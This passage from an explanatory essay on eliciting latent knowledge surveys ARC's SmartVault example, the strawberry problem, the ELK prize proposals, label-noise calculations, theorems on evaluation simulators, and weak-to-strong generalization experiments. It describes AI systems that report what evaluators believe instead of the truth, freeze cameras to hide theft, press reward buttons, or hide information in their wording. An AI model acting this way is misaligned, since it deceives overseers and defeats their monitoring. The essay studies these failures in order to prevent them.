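human simulator: answer = *g*(*H*(*v*, *a*))

Here *T* translates the predictor's state into human terms, *H* is the picture of events a person would form, and *g* looks up the answer in the result.

Suppose the vault's AI considers a plan that repeatedly reads one location in the camera's memory. This corrupts the neighbouring memory and freezes the picture, because of a property of transistors that no human knows about. A robber then steals the diamond. The predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in the robber's bag, but the predicted video shows it on the pedestal.

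| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The picture freezes and the robber takes the diamond | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

Only cases like the first two appear in the training data, and both reporters get them right. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on answers without mistakes doesn't favor an AI that tells the truth over one that says what the questioner thinks is true. If the answers contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better. If training produces the human simulator, nothing stops the search from choosing plans that freeze the picture.

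Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but reply that a method that fails in such a simple case can't be relied on in a complicated one. They count only clear failures, where a model gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete while knowing better. They have no definition of "knowing", but one of their informal signs is a feature that lowers the model's loss because it correlates robustly with the fact. This is close to Shea's view that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains success at a task.

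### The diamond and the strawberry

The choice between the reporters is the distal-content problem in a trained system. The chain is

diamond in the vault → camera shows a diamond → person believes it is there → person answers "yes"

The direct translator's answers track whether the diamond is there, which is the start of the chain, while the human simulator's answers track what the person believes. With the code network, it was unclear what the feature represented. Here we assume the predictor represents the diamond, but the reporter might never use that representation, so a better predictor would not solve the problem.

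*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which an AI is taught to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry. The labels fit the concept "strawberry", but they also fit "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". An AI with one of the last two goals might make a convincing plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button.

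Yudkowsky argued that concepts further along the chain from strawberry to label fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model of the control room can explain the label, while facts about strawberries cannot. The AI's own experiments would also favor these later concepts, since pressing the button always yields a positive label. The problem might also appear late, when an AI that had long understood strawberries came to understand people.

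How far this argument applies depends on what the learner can observe. The code network receives only program text, so it can't predict the reviewer's slips of the finger, but a model that also received video from the reviewer's office might learn to.

Christiano and colleagues consider Yudkowsky's problem essentially the same as theirs. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with flawed labels, but they see a more basic difficulty, which is that perfect labels would still fit both the reporter that translates and the one that simulates a human.

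### Better data

Christiano and colleagues test remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but needn't be likely, so a counterexample shows only that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the observer would get the answer wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, one who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training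 and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that humans can follow. For instance, a future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the compute needed by one that could also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training, since developers might otherwise skip it. The method therefore can't depend on assistants being able to teach people everything the system knows.

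A more speculative idea is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. But the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer the original questions.

### Penalties on the reporter

If data can't separate the two reporters, training could penalise a property that only the human simulator has, such as complexity. A complexity penalty might favour the translator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping may grow with the predictor, and the simulator's length depends only on the human model, so the penalty could favour the simulator once the predictor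 is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The translator must store the exact cell pattern for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns, while the description of how the objects behave grows more slowly.

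A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to infer each answer from the video. But if the training questions are easy for a human, the simulator needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to search a net with 10¹³ nodes. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a carefully chosen set of hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

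"Eliciting latent knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the end, whereas the translator needs only the earlier computation of where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera flawlessly and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so the penalty favours a reporter that reports the belief.

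Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might detect the diamond by comparing node 38 with node 187, which would produce gibberish in any other net, whereas a simulator can work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a simulator could escape the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and answering nonsensically if they were wrong. It would have to store a description of the right predictor, but that description could be short even for a large predictor, such as a simulation based on a few physical laws.

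### Consistency across inputs

Human simulation might also leave traces that are visible only across many answers. Suppose there is usually a 1% chance that the vault stops a robber and a 1% chance of camera tampering that makes the diamond look safe. Some plans have a harmless-looking property *X* that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people still assume the chance is 1%.

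For plans with property *X*, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who sees such a video considers a successful defence and tampering equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance that the diamond is safe and a 25% chance of tampering, but less than a 1% chance of both. If the two were independent, both would be true about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports a 1% chance of safety, a 49% chance of tampering and about a 0.5% chance of both, as expected if the two were independent. Penalising such suspicious correlations would favour the translator.

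A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. To do so, it must identify where human expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. It could instead use a smaller model. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might find enough human errors with almost no added computation. Christiano and colleagues say their argument here is far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still work.

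### Ensembles and the prize proposals

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to cope with a powerful model at short notice, they would train many reporters, using different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. All the reporters would have learned to match human answers in training. If one later reported tampering where a human would not have, the most likely explanation would be that the others were simulating humans, so a single honest reporter would be enough to catch the tampering. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

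In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. It also found a further counterexample for each family of winning ideas.

Some entrants proposed training several reporters and selecting those whose answers agreed. This reverses the alarm rule and does worse, because if training favours human simulators, most of the reporters will be human simulators and their answers will agree.

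Another popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal activity. Honest answers carry information about that activity which a simulated human's answers leave out. However, a human simulator could still pass this information along through its choice of words. If training blocked that, it could encode the information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

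Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous, meaning that it gives similar answers in similar situations. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The last two robberies are almost identical, but the answer from a reporter that simulates a human jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising this jump requires a measure of how similar two situations are. Distance between the predictor's internal states may not be a good measure, because if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

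Three entries proposed training the reporter gradually, by building a series of ever stronger predictors and adjusting the reporter slightly at each step. This reflects a common view among machine learning researchers that small updates are enough to keep a model honest if it was trained to be honest early on. The center replied that a predictor may at some point acquire an entirely new way of making predictions. Extending the translator to cover it could take more than a small update, and simulating a human for the new part might be easier.

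Other people suggested training the model with increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled.

### When the labels contain mistakes

Most of this argument assumes perfect labels. Any systematic error favours the human simulator, so a penalty would also have to outweigh that advantage. Christiano and colleagues set this aside partly because they expect that a training method that really favours the translator would tolerate a small number of errors.

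"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests ways to reduce errors. One is to have a person compare the reporter's answer with an alternative, instead of training the reporter to match human answers exactly. The reporter incurs a loss of 1 only if its answer is unambiguously worse, so guesses and arbitrary human preferences have no effect. A second AI could also point out how the person might be wrong, so that the person declines to judge doubtful cases.

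The remaining errors would have to be very rare. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" puts the acceptable error rate well below 1 in 10,000 if the reporter needs 10,000 examples, and at about one in a billion if it needs a billion. In the invented example of the code reviewer, 40 of the 1,000 programs that activated the feature had an overflow that the reviewer missed, which is hundreds of times the looser limit. Letting the reviewer abstain when unsure wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't notice an overflow feels no doubt, but an AI critic that knew about overflows could.

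Christiano and colleagues also propose looking for the labeling errors that most affect which reporter training produces. If a few bad labels determine the outcome, they should have an unusually large influence on answers where the two reporters differ. Developers could trace that influence, then relabel or remove the examples. To do this, they need some cases where they know the reporters would disagree.

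### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers could skip the reporter and look for the answer inside the predictor. In the simplest case, a single neuron would represent whether the diamond is in the room, and they could read its activity. Christiano and colleagues note that even then, researchers might mistakenly pick a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron, since both neurons would match the labels in ordinary cases. They think researchers might rule this out by examining how the neuron relates to others. For example, it should depend on what the camera shows only if it represents human belief.

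Christiano and colleagues expect more trouble when a familiar concept corresponds to a complicated function of many neurons. The more freedom researchers have in choosing the function, the easier it is to find one that produces the expected answers, whatever the network represents. Researchers would then need rules for choosing among interpretations, similar to the consistency checks and penalties already proposed for reporters. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard interpretability and training a reporter as closely related approaches to the same problem.

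Even a reporter that is certain to be a translator may translate words wrongly. It has to match each human word with something in the predictor, and many different matches may fit the human answers used in training. For example, it could match "diamond" with the predictor's representation of what people take to be diamonds, or of something else that happened to fit the answers. The human answers are the only source of correction, because the predictor can't point out a bad translation as a speaker of a human language could.

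More data and a penalty on complexity would rule out many accidental matches. But logicians have general procedures for constructing an interpretation that makes any consistent set of sentences true. A reporter could in principle work out what a person would answer and then construct an interpretation of the predictor that agrees with those answers. The answers would be "true" translations under that interpretation, but the reporter would be no more useful than a human simulator.

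This objection resembles the disjunction problem, because in both cases too many meanings fit the past examples. Christiano and colleagues allow for the objection, saying that they cannot specify exactly what a translator's functions should do, or why such functions should exist at all. Their intuition is that the predictor's concepts and human concepts both correspond to the same reality. On this view, a good translation goes from one to the other through that reality, but the training score measures only whether the answers match.

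One response is to train the reporter on the readings of interpretability experts, who look at how the predictor works as well as at its answers. The experts could also follow the predictor through training and record when each concept first appears. A network's history would then have a practical use, whether or not teleosemantics is right that history determines content. The reporter would still learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, so the problem of the evaluator remains.

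### Hopes in 2021 and work since then

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of a major advance within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

The prize contest made it clearer why the problem is hard, but it produced no solution. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center was most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own structure is, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a coherent story. The center admitted that it could not yet say what such a "reason" was. It later published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on the practice of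 treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them, and called formalizing this practice an open problem central to its approach to ELK. In May 2025 David Matolcsi was still writing about obstacles in the center's research agenda, including how to estimate very low probabilities.

Other researchers worked on ELK in existing models, where a method can be useful without working in every conceivable case. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, started a project to recover latent knowledge from trained networks.

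## Which content label errors favour: a calculation and an impossibility proof

Christiano and colleagues argued that mistakes in the labels would favour a reporter that simulates its evaluators. We can calculate the size of that advantage in the code-reviewer example, using invented figures. The network trains on 1,000 programs, half of them correct, and 50 of the reviewer's labels are wrong. The readout could rely on a feature that is active on exactly the correct programs, or on one that is active on exactly the programs this reviewer would pass. Which feature fits the labels better depends on how the 50 mistakes arose.

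### Fifty missed overflows

Suppose first that the reviewer passed 50 overflow bugs and judged everything else correctly. The reviewer-tracking feature then matches all 1,000 labels, so the readout can predict each one with near certainty and the loss falls almost to zero.

The truth-tracking feature does equally well on the 500 correct programs, which all received a pass. But it is inactive on all 500 faulty ones, and 50 of those also received a pass. A readout that has only this feature must give every faulty program the same probability *p* of passing. Their total loss is

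−50 ln *p* − 450 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals the share that passed, 50/500 or 0.1. Each overflow then costs 2.30 and each of the other bugs 0.105, for a total of 115.1 + 47.4 = 162.5. Averaged over the 1,000 programs, that is about 0.16. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A readout with no feature at all would give every program a 55% chance and lose 0.69 nats on each, so the truth-tracking feature already removes about three quarters of the loss.

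The loss on a label also measures compression, because it is the number of nats needed to write that label in a code built from the model's predictions (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). The minimum description length principle, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) applies to neural networks, selects the model that minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. Under the two-part code in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a model with a longer description is therefore selected over a shorter one only if it shortens the data's description by at least as much.

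By this standard, the reviewer-tracking feature can be up to about 160 nats more complex than the truth-tracking one and still be favoured. That is 234 bits, or about 29 characters of plain text. This leaves little room to define integer overflow from scratch, but it may be plenty for a network that already has a feature for overflows and only needs to connect it. The allowance also grows with the data, reaching about 160,000 nats for a million programs with the same rate of mistakes, while the description of an overflow stays the same length.

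The reviewer-tracking feature may not need the 160-nat allowance. For a network that learns about code only from these labels, ignoring overflows is probably simpler than detecting them, so simplicity and the labels would both favour that feature. The allowance matters when correctness is the simpler idea, as it might be for a model that has already read a lot of code.

Bayesian statistics gives a similar trade-off. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a result for models trained on *n* examples, in which a complex, accurate solution beats a simple, less accurate one roughly when

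*n* × (difference in average loss) > (difference in λ) × ln *n*.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the complexity of a solution. With 1,000 programs the left side is 162.5 and ln *n* is 6.9, so Bayesian inference favours the reviewer-tracking solution unless its λ is more than about 24 higher. With 10,000 programs the limit rises to about 176. When labels contain systematic errors, a preference for simplicity can therefore protect the intended property, but only while data are scarce. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worried about the opposite case, in which the accurate solution is the intended one and training stops at a simpler substitute. They caution that gradient descent may not find the solution that Bayesian inference would favour.

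However, loss depends only on the network's outputs. A network could have one feature that accurately represents correct code and another for overflows, with a readout that passes a program when either is active. Its loss would be as low as the reviewer-tracking network's. The 50 mistakes therefore push the network's outputs toward the reviewer's verdicts but don't determine what its earlier features represent.

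### Fifty slips of the hand

Now suppose that the reviewer knows about overflows but hits the wrong key 5% of the time, on 25 correct programs and 25 faulty ones. The best a readout can do with the truth-tracking feature is to give correct programs a 95% chance of a pass and faulty ones a 5% chance. The loss per program is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats,

slightly more than in the overflow case. But because the slips are random, no feature can do better on new programs.

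The network could still memorise the 50 slips, which would save at most 199 nats. Recording which programs were affected takes about 196 nats, because there are so many ways to choose 50 programs out of 1,000, and recording how many there were takes a few more. The list therefore takes about as many nats as it saves. A list of the 50 overflows would take about 160 nats and be no more worthwhile. But the overflows have something in common, so a single rule can replace the list, and the rule does not get longer as more programs are added.

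Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for storage in this way, and large networks do memorise, though they may do so late in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll's team in which small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) first approached a solution that generalised and later settled on one that memorised.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a measure that separates the two kinds of mistake without reference to complexity. For a yes-or-no question, let η be the probability that a program is correct and η̃ the probability that its label is "pass". The relative signal strength is

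(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), or zero if this is negative.

A correct program whose label has a 5% chance of being flipped scores 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so its label is almost as informative as a perfect one. An overflowing program that the reviewer always passes scores zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share ε of inputs has too little signal, any method that learns only from the flawed labels will, in the worst case, have an error rate at least ε/2 higher than the best possible classifier's. If 5% of programs overflow, that is 2.5 percentage points, however many programs the reviewer labels. Training as if the labels were perfect keeps the excess error below 5 points plus a term that shrinks with more data. More sophisticated corrections therefore have little to gain without further assumptions about the errors.

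Label errors change a classifier's best guess for a given kind of input only if they make the wrong label the more likely one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that classifiers of handwritten digits stayed accurate even with patterned errors, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. Suppose the reviewer missed 50 of 125 overflows, or 40%. The best guess for an overflowing program would still be "fail", but a network that treated overflows as a separate class would have a loss about 78 nats lower than one that lumped all faulty programs together, because it could give overflows a 40% chance of being labelled "pass". Training can therefore favour representing the reviewer's blind spot even when the errors leave the final answers unchanged.

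The distinction between random and systematic errors also holds in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that random reward errors mostly slowed learning, while systematically rewarding wrong answers could halt or reverse it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

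When label errors are random, a feature that tracks the truth still achieves the lowest possible loss, but other features can match it. If the attentive reviewer is right about every program in the training set, a feature for "what the reviewer would pass when attentive" predicts the labels equally well, because the reviewer's random errors add the same loss to both features.

### A thousand correct labels

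In the last case, all 1,000 labels are correct because none of the programs contains an overflow and the reviewer makes no slips. Both features fit every label, so both reach zero loss. Which one the network learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions that fit the data and not others.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such a tie in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using a million strings that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires a valid string to have as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every transformer reached at least 99% accuracy on further strings of the same kind. They then tested the transformers on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing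 brackets but don't nest.

Most of the networks followed one rule or the other quite consistently. Single-layer networks never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the data). Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer networks toward nesting and three-layer networks toward counting. So there may be no general answer to which of two rules is simpler for a network. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its internal attention patterns on ordinary strings, before testing it on strings where the two rules disagree.

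*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. In one set of six-layer models, most random seeds produced a model that applied the correct grammatical rule to all the test sentences, and some produced one that applied a superficial word-order rule to all of them.

Several tendencies could break the tie for the code network. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, so training starts with a strong bias toward simple functions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that image classifiers can rely on a property that is easy to extract even when another property predicts the label better. Tidy structure and careful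 input checks are probably easier to extract from a program than the largest value a sum can reach, which would favour "code that looks right".

People disagree about how such tendencies affect large models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that if a model already has a good representation of what its trainers want, the intended behaviour may be the simplest fit to the training data, so the model may correct some of the trainers' errors. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply, in effect, that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that fits most of the training data is likely to be simpler than those values. For code, correctness has a short definition but can be hard to compute, and it is unclear whether the short definition or the difficulty of computing it matters more in a trained network.

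### Diagrams with an evaluator in them

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of the first and last cases. They use causal influence diagrams, which extend the kind of Bayes net used for the SmartVault. Besides chance variables for facts about the world, these diagrams have decision variables for an agent's choices and utility variables for the resulting score. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing.

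In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, the chance variables include the actual weather, the readings in the report and the question, and the decision is the agent's answer. Suppose the wind gauge breaks and the report always reads "no wind". This is a new distribution, because one variable, the wind reading, now depends on its causes differently. If the score still depends on the real weather, the best policy is to ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other readings, or from how often it is windy. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally under each.

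The second example is very close to the code reviewer. An agent predicts whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. In the diagram, *Y* is whether the code is correct, *E* is the engineer's best guess about *Y*, and *D* is the agent's answer. The utility is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. The engineer can observe *Y* for ordinary snippets, but for snippets with subtle faults has to guess it from whatever else is visible. An agent whose answer always matches the engineer's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". This term generalises the human simulator from the SmartVault, since the evaluator could also be a test suite or another model.

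### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the diagram of the real environment from a second diagram that describes the agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the same variables. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is truthful if *Y* really equals *y*. It is honest if *y* is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every other value *ŷ*,

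with the probabilities taken from the agent's own diagram.

A football referee can make an honest but untrue call for different reasons. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, the referee may repeat one of their rare mistakes because the information to do better isn't available. Another referee may have perfect linesmen but rule out a good goal after wrongly concluding that they have taken bribes. This referee had the right information but rejected it because of a false belief about the linesmen.

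Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which neither failure occurs. It applies in suitable environments where the agent's observations single out a most probable value of *Y* and that value is almost certainly the true one. Above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is then always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt. That paper showed that an agent which performs well under a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Let δ be the agent's regret, the expected score it loses compared with the best policy. The probabilities in the agent's diagram differ from the real ones by at most an amount proportional to δ. The real probability of the true value, given the observations, is 1, so once δ is small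 enough, the agent's probability for it must exceed one half, which makes the true value its best guess.

Developers can't observe an agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers, which for a sufficiently capable agent amounts to rewarding honest ones. This becomes difficult when the developers can't check the answers.

### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Two further definitions describe that difficulty. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity if, under every training distribution, the training objective and some other objective have the same optimal policies. Formally, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is robustly capable at the training objective on the training distributions, but on new distributions is robustly capable at some other objective and scores very badly on the original one.

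Lemma 1 has two conditions. The training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended training objective and another that diverges substantially from it elsewhere. If both conditions hold, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues the other objective everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended objective, so training doesn't rule it out, but it fails at that objective elsewhere.

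Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The agent scores a point only when it matches the evaluator, so its optimal answer is the evaluator's most probable verdict. By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, a capable agent's best guess about the truth differs from that verdict.

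The theorem applies to the 50 missed overflows. It doesn't apply to the random slips, because correct programs are still most likely to be passed and faulty ones to be failed. It also doesn't apply to a reviewer who misses 40% of overflows, but it does apply to one who misses 60%. The theorem has a sharper cutoff here than the loss calculation because its utility rewards only the final answer, whereas the usual training loss also rewards accurate probabilities.

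Theorem 5.2 covers the case of 1,000 correct labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution, and the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues prove this with two utilities, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two have the same optimal policies throughout training but different ones where the evaluator errs, so Lemma 1 applies.

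| The reviewer's labels | Extra loss from tracking the truth | Result that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 overflows passed | About 0.16 nats per program | Theorem 5.1: a robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator |
| 50 random slips | None | Neither theorem; the agent may still have an incentive to be honest |
| No mistakes | None | Theorem 5.2: the agent may simulate the evaluator |

### How far the theorems reach

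Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, so "correct" means the same thing to both. This sets aside the translation problem, which much of the work on the SmartVault addressed. The assumption makes the developers' task easier. If anything, this strengthens the negative result, because correct feedback can't guarantee honesty even when no translation is needed.

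Robust capability is a more doubtful assumption, because a network can do well in training without the near-optimal performance under a wide range of shifts that Theorem 4.1 assumes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. After the model was trained further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical force law, which suggests that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

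A code network of this kind that scored well on the reviewer's labels would still approve programs with overflows, but it might do so because nothing inside it distinguished them from working programs. Its answers would then be false but not dishonest. That would limit how far Theorem 5.1 applies, because the theorem describes an agent that has the right answer and gives a different one. It is therefore most relevant to systems more capable than their evaluators.

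The borrowed result also requires that the agent's answer not change anything else that determines its score. This condition fails if the answer persuades the rater to change their mind, or if the agent's actions alter the world it is reporting on. Friedl and colleagues cite work that partly extends the result to such cases.

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on indifference. Formally, a training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. "May produce" therefore expresses the developers' ignorance and gives no probability. The theorem holds whether the chance of getting an evaluation simulator is one in a million or close to certain. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, as the 270 bracket classifiers show, but depth and weight decay affected those biases in ways that few people would have predicted. A bias helps developers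 only if they have good reason to think it favours honesty, and the theorem shows that perfect scores in training can't provide that reason.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a different framework that does yield probabilities. It represents the trainers' intention as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own loss, test cases and acceptable level of loss. Developers train on some requirements and then test on freshly drawn ones. The simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements, with 10 examples each, to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population than on its training requirements, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence. Both measures penalise a violation by its square, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers only the population from which the requirements are drawn. If each requirement were the judgment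 of a different reviewer, and no reviewer knew about overflows, the code network would pass the test and still miss every overflow.

The impossibility result covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it does not apply to feedback that uses a network's internal activity. If researchers could identify a feature that represents correctness, they could reward the network for basing its answers on it, but the difficulty would then be identifying that feature.

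If training produces an evaluation simulator, developers can also try to change which evaluator it simulates. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does this by adding a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describing a better evaluator when the model is in use. In one small experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward favoured agreement with the user to varying degrees. The prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time they described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a level absent from training. The model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The nine training runs differed only in their random seed, and the model learned to follow the description in six of them.

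## Experiments that train models on flawed labels

Friedl and colleagues' theorems describe idealised agents. To see how much real networks copy their evaluators' mistakes, researchers train a model on partly wrong labels for a task whose right answers they know, then score the model against those answers.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023, when a team at OpenAI wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human and a much larger one for the more capable system. They first fine-tuned (trained further) the small model, or "weak supervisor", on correct labels, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, or "strong student", on the supervisor's labels. Finally,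 they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the highest accuracy one could expect from the student. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the photographs correctly. A student built on a newer network reached 63.7% with correct labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points, or about 58% of the gap. A student built on a stronger network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels but 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered only 42% of its gap despite being more accurate.

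The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on training a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and whose score then serves as a reward for a chatbot). Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Share of the gap that ordinary fine-tuning recovered |
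|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting human preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. On the language questions, they added a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked on every task.

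The results were weakest on the task most similar to training on human approval. The "correct" labels in that task were people's preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned only to predict approval.

### How much the students copied

A student model can be more accurate than its supervisor and still have copied many of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, its student answers 860 correctly, and the ceiling is 900. The student has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor also made all 140 of the student's errors, the two models agree on 940 questions. If they share only 60 errors and the student's other 80 are new, they agree on 780. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor on 800, so agreement well above the supervisor's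 accuracy suggests that the student has copied its errors.

Burns and colleagues found this sign in all three tasks. They also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited.

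Copying also increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 points. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a similar sequence mathematically in small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but training too long could then make it worse.

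### Errors a student can simulate

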